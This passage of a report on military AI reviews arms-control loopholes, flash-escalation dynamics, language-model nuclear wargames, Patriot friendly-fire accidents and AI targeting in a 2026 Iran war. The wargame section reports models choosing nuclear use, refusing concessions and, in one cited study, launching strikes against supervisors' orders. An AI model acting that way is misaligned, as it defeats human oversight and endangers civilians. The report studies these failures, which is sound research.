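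The result depends heavily on the numbers used. Potter (1977) lists missile accuracy, reliability, payload and the hardness of the silos among the variables that matter. If each warhead had only a 30 per cent chance of success, two would destroy a silo 51 per cent of the time, and an attacker with three warheads per missile would use more missiles than it destroyed. Pavel Podvig's research on Soviet records later suggested that Soviet missiles in the 1970s were not accurate enough to threaten most American silos. The example also leaves out submarines, which could have retaliated whatever happened to the silos, and the possibility that the victim would launch before the warheads arrived. So MIRVs did not give either side a disarming first strike, but they did increase the fear of one. South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Series* notes that American opponents of the next treaty, SALT II, used the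 vulnerability of the silos as a main argument against it.

Kissinger came to regret the outcome. In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a 1983 essay in Time, he wrote that multiple warheads were bound to restore the attacker's advantage and had "doomed the SALT approach". He explained that the administration had been reluctant to give up the only offensive programme it had money for, had doubted that Soviet missiles would soon become accurate enough, and had hinted at a ban, but Moscow ignored the hints. Arms Control Wonk (2009) calls his accounts "a bit disingenuous" and asks why anyone would merely hint at something so central. Smith thought neither side had been serious. In a passage of his memoir that Krepon reprints in *Why MIRV?*, he describes their proposals for a ban as an "ingenious and disingenuous" mismatch.

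Kieninger explains that satellites and radar could have monitored an earlier ban on MIRV flight tests. Once a side had finished testing, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried, and the Soviet Union would not allow inspections. American officials had proposed a freeze on testing new weapons in January 1967, and the first MIRV test came in August 1968, so the period when a ban would have been easy to verify was short. That period may be even shorter for military AI, since an army can train and test a targeting system indoors.

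Later limits came slowly. The *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* of November 1975 has an article on MIRVs, but the United States never ratified the treaty that followed. START I, signed in 1991, was the first treaty to take effect that capped both sides' strategic warheads. Its successor would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but never came into force. The United States removed the last multiple warheads from its land-based missiles in 2014, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but kept them on its submarines.

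### The test ban as the safer outlet

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the strongest case for redirection. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground, as long as no radioactive debris crossed their borders.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal, and states continued to carry them out in large numbers. Of the roughly 2,050 nuclear tests to date, about 1,500 were underground, and the great majority of those came after the treaty. But much less radioactive material reached the air. The United Nations committee that studies radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 millisieverts and had fallen to about 0.005 by 2000, compared with about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural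 sources. Doses were much higher near the test sites, where people had the most to gain from the ban.

The treaty does not account for the whole fall. Much of the radioactive material from earlier tests would have decayed anyway, and France and China, which did not sign, went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. Underground tests also sometimes leaked. In December 1970, one called Baneberry released a radioactive cloud from the Nevada desert. Even so, several hundred more explosions in the open air would almost certainly have done more harm than the same explosions in tunnels and shafts.

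The 1963 test ban still allowed underground tests, which gave armed forces most of what they wanted from testing without exposing the public to fallout, the main immediate harm. But the ban did little to slow the development of weapons. American laboratories used underground tests to develop the small warheads that made MIRVs practical, which helped make possible the dangerous competition in MIRVs that the 1972 arms agreement left open.

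Further limits followed the 1963 partial test ban too. In 1974 Washington and Moscow agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, though that treaty took effect only in 1990. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. A complete ban, opened for signature in 1996, has not entered into force. Doty (1975), in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, considers the 1963 treaty particularly important because it introduced the two powers to "the practice of verified restraint". On this view, a partial ban can prepare the way for a fuller one.

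A ban on superintelligence would resemble the test ban in that it would directly remove a danger to everyone, including the state carrying out the banned activity. But it would leave states with a worse substitute. An underground test gave a weapons designer nearly the same information as a test in the air, whereas drones and hacking tools would not give a government what it hopes to get from superintelligence. Governments would therefore be more tempted to cheat than they were under the test ban.

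### Versailles and the German rocket

The negotiators in the other three cases knew what they were leaving open, but the Treaty of Versailles of 1919 is the usual example of a gap that nobody noticed. It banned Germany from having an air force, tanks or submarines and tightly restricted its heavy guns, but it did not mention long-range rockets, which did not yet exist. The German army began a rocket programme around 1930 and hired the engineer Wernher von Braun in 1932. The programme led to the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, which Germany fired at London, Antwerp and other cities from September 1944.

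Walter Dornberger, the officer who ran the programme, encouraged the view that the treaty had led to the rocket. In his memoirs he describes an army looking for new weapons that would not break the treaty's terms. Michael Neufeld's standard history of the programme gives the loophole much less weight. The German army was already breaking the treaty on a large scale, and during the 1920s it set up secret schools in the Soviet Union to train pilots and tank crews and to test poison gas. A ban on rockets would probably not have stopped it from developing them. German artillery officers also had other reasons to be interested in rockets, such as wanting to outrange the giant gun that had shelled Paris in 1918. The programme got most of its money after Hitler openly repudiated the treaty's military clauses in 1935, when Germany no longer needed a loophole. The loophole may have made rockets more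 attractive at the start, but it does not explain why Germany built the V-2.

The victors also imposed Versailles on one defeated country rather than bargaining with a rival, so Germany had no say in what stayed open and every reason to look for ways round the treaty. The case is still a useful warning about how hard it is to foresee what an unrestricted technology will become. The V-2 rocket killed thousands of people, and thousands more died as forced labourers in the factory that made it, but it did little to change the course of the war. Intercontinental missiles descended from it, and SALT I froze the number of their launchers in 1972, more than half a century after Versailles.

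### How much the treaties explain

We can't observe how the arms races of the 1920s and 1970s would have gone without the Washington treaty and SALT I, and both races were already under pressure before the treaties. Costlow quotes the Japanese navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, who said before the Washington conference that there was "no chance" of completing his battleship programme and that he wanted to scrap it. Britain could not easily afford its new ships either. Without a treaty, the navies might have cut back on battleships anyway and spent some of the savings on cruisers.

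Technology is the main alternative explanation. President Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965, four years before SALT began, largely to get past the missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. The 1972 treaty on missile defences removed most of that justification, and Kissinger told the Senate that the "premium on MIRVs" might now fall, but both sides still deployed them. SALT I did not start the race in warheads, though it failed to stop it and may have sped it up. A more recent example from Costlow has the same problem with timing. He suggests that New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, may have shifted Russian effort to intermediate-range missiles. But American intelligence officials say work on the main missile in question began in the mid-2000s, before the treaty existed.

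Sometimes a weapon's design shows the treaty's influence. Five navies with different coasts, enemies and budgets all built cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and it is hard to think of a reason other than the treaty limit. The converted carriers are similar evidence. Neither example shows how many cruisers or carriers the navies would have built without the treaty, but both make it hard to attribute the whole change to technology. No comparable evidence exists for MIRVs or German rockets.

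Writers also choose these cases because of how they ended. The literature on redirection includes treaties that moved effort into a famous weapon but usually omits those that moved it nowhere. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 closed a continent to military bases, and hardly anyone asks where that competition went, because no substitute race followed. So these four treaties cannot show how often redirection happens or how often it turns out badly. This objection applies less to Smith's warning, which he gave three years before SALT I. His warning suggests that officials can sometimes recognise a dangerous outlet while they still have time to close it.

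The timing is better established than the causes. After the earlier treaties, states took eight years to limit cruisers, eleven to agree on a ceiling for underground tests and nineteen to sign a treaty that limited strategic warheads and later took effect. They might have less time in a military AI race. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given level of AI capability would fall more than 6,500-fold in eight years, the time between the Washington and London treaties.

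## Crisis simulations and the risk of escalation at machine speed

The arms races that those treaties redirected took years to develop, so governments had time to notice what the treaties had left unrestricted. Automated weapons could turn a border incident into a battle within minutes. Researchers have studied this danger through an analogy with the stock market and through games in which people or AI models play the leaders of rival states.

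### How two correct responses become a battle

Flash escalation can happen even if every machine follows its rules correctly. For example, two armed forces might each give an automated system rules for responding to an attack. One system detects something hostile and responds. The other classifies that response as a new attack and responds in turn. The exchange continues until somebody interrupts it or one side runs out of weapons.

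Suppose two hostile neighbours, A and B, guard their border with drone systems. Each system takes ten seconds to launch twice as many drones as it has just seen the other side launch. Then A's radar mistakes a bird for a drone.

| Seconds after the mistake | Who launches | Drones launched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 2 |
| 10 | B | 4 |
| 30 | B | 16 |
| 60 | A | 128 |
| 90 | B | 1,024 |

If an officer needs 90 seconds to notice the alarm, check it and order a halt, the two sides will have launched 2,046 drones by then. If each system took 45 seconds to respond, the two sides would have launched only 14. The rule makes the exchange grow, but its size by the time a person can step in depends on how fast the systems respond.

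More generally, suppose A launches *a* times as many drones as it sees, and B launches *b* times as many. Each full round multiplies the exchange by *ab*, so it grows if *ab* is more than 1 and shrinks if it is less. A might choose a restrained rule, with *a* at 0.8, and still end up in a growing exchange if *b* is 1.5, because 0.8 × 1.5 is 1.2. A cannot find this out by testing its own system, because the result also depends on *b*, which B keeps secret.

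Real drones take minutes to cross a border, stocks run out, and few commanders would choose a rule as crude as doubling. The arithmetic fits radar jamming and cyberattacks better, because they can take effect almost at once. It also suggests that a system that only shoots down what enters its own airspace is safer than one that strikes back across the border, because it gives the other side much less to respond to.

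### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems reinforcing each other's actions comes from finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. Staff of the two federal market regulators investigated and reported their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

At 2:32 pm a fund manager's program began to sell E-Minis, contracts whose value follows an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought these contracts for about nine minutes and then began to sell heavily themselves. Their selling raised the volume, so the fund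 manager's program sold faster. For the next minute and a half, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth because too few other buyers remained.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. The pause was enough to break the loop, although nobody had yet worked out what was wrong. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price began to rise. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's program kept selling as before until 2:51.

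This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build similar pauses into automated weapons, but a war has no equivalent of an exchange that can stop both sides. If one side pauses alone, it risks losing its forces. The Chicago pause also covered only one market. Many individual shares went through their own crisis from about 2:45, and some briefly traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, but nobody can undo an air strike. Some investors also profit by buying when prices fall too far, which pulls prices back towards normal, whereas armies have no such incentive to calm a battle.

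In another respect, the comparison with trading programs may understate the danger. Those programs interact every day, so their owners can learn how they behave together, but the automated forces of two rivals may not interact until a crisis. An enemy could also deliberately trigger the escalation loop. At RAND workshops on AI and nuclear war, many experts worried that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, corrupting its training data or manipulating its inputs.

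### RAND's game with thinking machines

RAND, an American research organisation that works for the armed forces, has also tested the idea with human players. Its *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame about a conventional conflict in which players used autonomous systems and chose how much freedom to give them. The players used these settings to show the other side how determined they were. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation.

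The players' use of the settings fits Schelling's argument that a side can make a threat more believable in bargaining by giving up some of its power to back down. A commander does this by handing control to a machine, but also gives up the chance to correct the machine's mistakes. A crisis can therefore give commanders a reason to remove human judgement when it matters most.

Wong and colleagues also suggest that crewed ships and aircraft may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting human signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. In the border example, B might launch fewer drones than it could to show restraint. A person might recognize this, but A's system would only count the drones.

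A single exploratory game cannot show how often any of this would happen, and Wong and colleagues recommend running more games. But their game is more relevant to the permitted race than most of the later studies, because it dealt with autonomous forces in the field. The later studies mostly examine what language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, would do in a leader's place.

### The first language-model games

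Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, set up a world of eight fictional nations, all played by copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The prompts did not mention that the world was a simulation. The researchers tested five models from 2023 in three situations and ran each combination ten times. These are the results for the neutral situation, in which nobody had attacked anyone at the start:

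| Model | Violent but non-nuclear actions | Nuclear attacks | Nuclear attacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 0.03% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 20.4 |

Because the nations took several hundred actions in each run, a rate of 0.21 per cent meant more than one nuclear attack per simulated fortnight. All the models built up their military strength, even though the game also rewarded disarmament with more political stability and influence abroad. Some runs escalated suddenly, with no pattern the researchers could predict.

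GPT-4 Base had not gone through the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. It once explained a nuclear attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." The same system with that training never launched a nuclear attack in these runs, so the training matters. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They gave some nations the goal of changing the world order, so even the neutral situation contained a conflict.

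Their game had no human players to compare with the models. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, divided them into 48 teams and gave them a crisis near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon. They then learned that the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and had to decide what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating whole teams' discussions.

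The three models chose 16, 10 and 9 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and the results did not change significantly even when the prompt described them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths". A headquarters that used such a model to simulate a debate among advisers would therefore have received agreement without any real debate.

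### Newer models with nuclear weapons

Developers have since replaced all the models tested in those two studies. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

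In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and in 76 per cent at least one side threatened a much larger strategic attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear threats and attacks.

The models reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level that a rule for random accidents then raised. Under this rule, a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. Ten such actions carry a 40 to 80 per cent chance of at least one accident. This part of the game most closely resembles flash escalation, because the opponent responds to an act that nobody chose.

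GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Even so, a defence ministry that tested this model only in crises without a deadline might have concluded that it was restrained.

### Why the results differ so much

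In Payne's game, the side that acted more forcefully in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap in force, and a large enough lead won the game. Victory depended on territory rather than lives, so a model that made no concessions may simply have been following the game's incentives.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* provides some evidence for this. League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states through a border crisis. The players avoided war, and did so again when one side received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They say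 they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

The models' tendency to escalate may also come from their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Both explanations could be true, and an army would have trouble avoiding either problem, because any military adviser needs an objective and any language model learns from what people have written.

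Models appeared less prone to escalate in a much larger test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, although they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

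The contrast with Payne's 95 per cent is smaller than it looks, because Payne's figure counts whole games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each of 31 decisions carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the rules and models, and from the pressure that builds up over many turns. Both studies used GPT-5.2, so the choice of models cannot explain the whole gap.

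Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. In the crisis scenarios, models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. The language of the prompt also matters. Some models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) recommended a nuclear strike much less often when reasoning in Japanese instead of English.

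*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test of models from late 2026, suggests that such problems persist. Fitoussi asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own side's civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when it would kill Chinese civilians and in none of 32 when it would kill Americans. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same family, did not show this pattern. The test was small, but it shows why an army could not approve one version of a model based on tests of another.

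### People escalate too

High rates of escalation by models mean little unless people would escalate less in the same position. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, 94 per cent of human teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second. Of the teams that began with de-escalation, 65 per cent turned aggressive after the misfire. The models' figure was higher, at 73 to 86 per cent, but the margins of error overlap.

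Experienced officials have escalated much further than that. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recalls that players in Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame, ended up in a nuclear exchange that ruined the world. The result shocked the participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control a nuclear war once it had begun. A game can frighten people into changing their plans, but the models in these studies faced no consequences and carried no lessons into the next game.

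Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players to compare with the models. Their results can show that models differ from each other and that their behavior changes with the prompt, but not that a model would be more dangerous than a president. Two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, so there is no real record against which to check the decisions of either models or humans.

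### What the games imply for the permitted race

Every model in these simulations is a general system, and the researchers gave it the broad job of reading a crisis, judging an opponent and choosing a national strategy. Drone-guidance software does none of this, so the simulations are not evidence against all military AI, although critics sometimes cite them that way.

The results are therefore mainly a reason not to give general models a role in command decisions. Their inconsistency is reason enough, even if the models are no more aggressive than people. A staff officer who asks the same question twice and gets a nuclear threat one time and a diplomatic note the other has learned very little about the crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a more serious failure in another set of simulations, where models launched nuclear strikes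 in violation of their supervisors' orders and better reasoning did not reduce the problem.

*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that open-ended wargames should be used to look for such failures. The games can expose a weakness, as when a model starts a war, but a model that keeps the peace in a game may still be unsafe. Matlin wants armed forces to keep the results out of planning and crisis response unless there is an auditable argument for relying on them.

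Redirection might not keep these models out of military headquarters. A language model that only gives advice can count as a tool under Tegmark's definition, and Hendrycks and colleagues want armed forces to bring AI into command systems. A plan that banned general agents but allowed general advisers would still permit the use against which the simulations provide the strongest evidence.

The simulations provide less evidence about narrow weapons. The worry about flash escalation with those weapons rests on the logic of the loop, the market crash and RAND's single game. Together, these make the danger plausible but don't establish how likely it is. They also suggest that the danger depends more on how armies connect and program their systems than on how intelligent the systems are.

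### Could faster information calm a crisis?

Some analysts expect AI to make crises safer. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that AI can recognise patterns in sensor data faster and more thoroughly than people, which could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and human analysts need ten minutes to confirm the launch, the leader has 20 minutes left to decide. Software that confirms it in one minute would leave 29.

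Better accuracy would also help. Suppose that on a given day the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 10,000. Then only one alarm in eleven is real. If AI cut false alarms by 90 percent, leaders would face far fewer alarms, and half would be real. But they would also have more reason to believe each alarm, including the false ones.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would be much larger and did not recommend retaliation. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* doubts that anyone can know whether an AI would have reached the same conclusion, since Soviet doctrine called for a rapid response. Petrov provided a check on the system because he reasoned about the enemy's intentions instead of relying on the sensors alone. An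 AI that processed the same faulty data faster would not have provided that check.

The games also give the optimists some support. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. But Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present systems could speed up escalation and give leaders more information than they can absorb.

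Faster analysis makes war less likely if leaders use the minutes it saves to check a warning or call the other side. But if their forces use those minutes to strike sooner, the rival has less time to think and a reason to automate its own response.

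## The record of autonomous weapons and AI targeting in use

Simulations are not the only evidence on automated warfare, because armed forces have used weapons that can fire without an order for decades. Automated air defences shoot at missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for people to handle alone. Some attack drones can follow a target, or search for one, after launch. Targeting software proposes targets to officers, who then order strikes with ordinary weapons. People decide different things in each case:

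| System | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence in semi-automatic mode | Detects and classifies objects | Whether to fire each time |
| Air defence in automatic mode | Detects, classifies and fires | Whether to stop a shot |
| Drone that follows a target | Steers to the target, even without a radio link | Which target to attack |
| Drone that searches for targets | Finds and attacks anything of a set type | Which area and type of target |
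| Targeting software | Finds and ranks targets, suggests weapons | Whether to approve each strike |

The last column describes what people are supposed to do, which may differ from what they do in practice. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) warns that "human in the loop" used to mean hands-on remote control but increasingly means someone pressing a "go" button with little idea of what the system is doing or why.

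### How Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces part of the problem to the system's origins. Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a missile defence system meant to intercept warheads at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war. Patriot engages targets at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and software can more easily mistake one object for another.

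The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the device that identifies the aircraft as friendly had failed, probably because it lost power, and that the cockpit gave no warning. As the Tornado descended, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery sent an encrypted challenge and got no answer. It could not use a second, unencrypted code because nobody had loaded it.

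The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see everything in the airspace. Instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, and both airmen died. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. An American inquiry, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed the rules.

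Commanders then told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the automatic mode could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, this precaution contributed to the second accident, on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and a battalion officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, its missile homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

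US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account of whether anyone meant to fire. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Their agreement made the operators "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch. If Central Command is right, connecting the batteries made the error worse, because the operators treated reports from similar equipment as independent confirmation.

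### Why testing did not prevent the accidents

Hawley calls these "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen in complex systems because their parts interact in unexpected ways. Suppose three safeguards protect a friendly aircraft: an encrypted reply, an unencrypted reply and a headquarters that knows where it is. If each fails independently on one flight in 20, all three fail on one flight in 8,000, or about five of the 41,000 flights that coalition aircraft made in the war. But if one missing radio link both cuts off headquarters and prevents the crew from getting the codes for the encrypted reply, as the British inquiry thought might have happened, all three fail on one flight in 400, or about 100 flights. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same results in both cases.

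The number of errors also depends on the number of flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With three million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce three errors on average. To be 95 per cent sure that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

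Better tests would have helped only if the Army had acted on the results, because some of the faults were already known. The Defense Science Board reported that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and operational tests before the war had produced similar incidents.

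The Army made changes afterwards. *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (U.S. Army, 2004) lists satellite radio links for battalion command posts and better software for classifying objects. The Army also changed the chain of command to add oversight, and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, that crews moved on before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software.

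After the second accident, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, but in a longer war an army might have to choose between a system that sometimes shoots down its own aircraft and having no missile defence.

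### Drones in Ukraine

Jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to automate their drones. If the enemy blocks the radio signal, a pilot can lose control of a drone just before it hits, but software can finish the attack by following the target the pilot has chosen. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise drones' success rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about 1.3 drones for each hit instead of nearly seven.

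In these attacks, a person still chooses the target. The evidence that drones in Ukraine choose their own targets is weaker. Russia has used many Lancets, drones that crash into their targets. A former commander of Ukraine's forces, cited by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, said the Lancet uses an Nvidia processor to track targets by itself. But tracking a target is different from selecting one. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) says only that the Lancet "reportedly" has autonomous targeting. It describes the Estonian THeMIS ground robot, also used in Ukraine, as having autonomous navigation and "potentially" autonomous targeting.

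In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had carried out attacks without human control on a small scale. This is the company's claim about its own product, and video of an explosion does not usually show whether a person or a program selected the target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote in a 2024 paper that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether armies have used autonomous modes in combat. They describe Turkey's Kargu-2 drone as able to recognise and attack particular people. Forces in Libya have used the drone, but that does not prove that it did so there.

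The war therefore provides good evidence that armies want autonomy and use it to guide drones to their targets, but much less evidence about what happens when large numbers of machines choose whom to attack.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used AI targeting on a much larger scale in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

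A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Officers may have had more time than that for each decision, because planners can prepare targets before a war. But information prepared in advance can become outdated, so it is important to check that it is still correct.

On the first day, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the strike killed 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in total, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Klare gives a figure of more than 170.

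A preliminary military inquiry blamed the Minab school strike on an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency classification that listed the building as a military site, according to the legal and security journal Just Security. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The targeting platform also contained warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials ignored these warnings for "expediency".

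Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame for the Iran school strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably ordinary human error rather than new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view. In September, press reports of an unpublished Pentagon review said the causes included reliance on Palantir's system, outdated intelligence, and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes.

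These accounts are compatible. People left the wrong entry in the database, the software passed it on, and officers working fast did not check it. This kind of mistake is older than AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Washington blamed outdated maps and databases. Maven probably added speed. Semafor says it reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. Analysts could have used some of the time saved to check targets. If they had spent half an hour comparing recent satellite images of each of the first 1,000 targets, the work would have taken 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people.

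Palantir said in September that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Claude, Anthropic's language model, was also used with Maven. The New York Times reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, but The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Anthropic had been in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models.

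Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November. Outsiders therefore cannot check who approved the strike, what Maven showed that person or how long they looked at it.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* says analysts should know when to question a machine's recommendations. Hawley's experience suggests this will be difficult. He found that people are very poor at watching a system that is usually right and stepping in when it is wrong, and that training only partly solves the problem.

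Claude's involvement also shows that the US military already uses a general language model inside a system with a narrow purpose.

### Why armies might field untested systems

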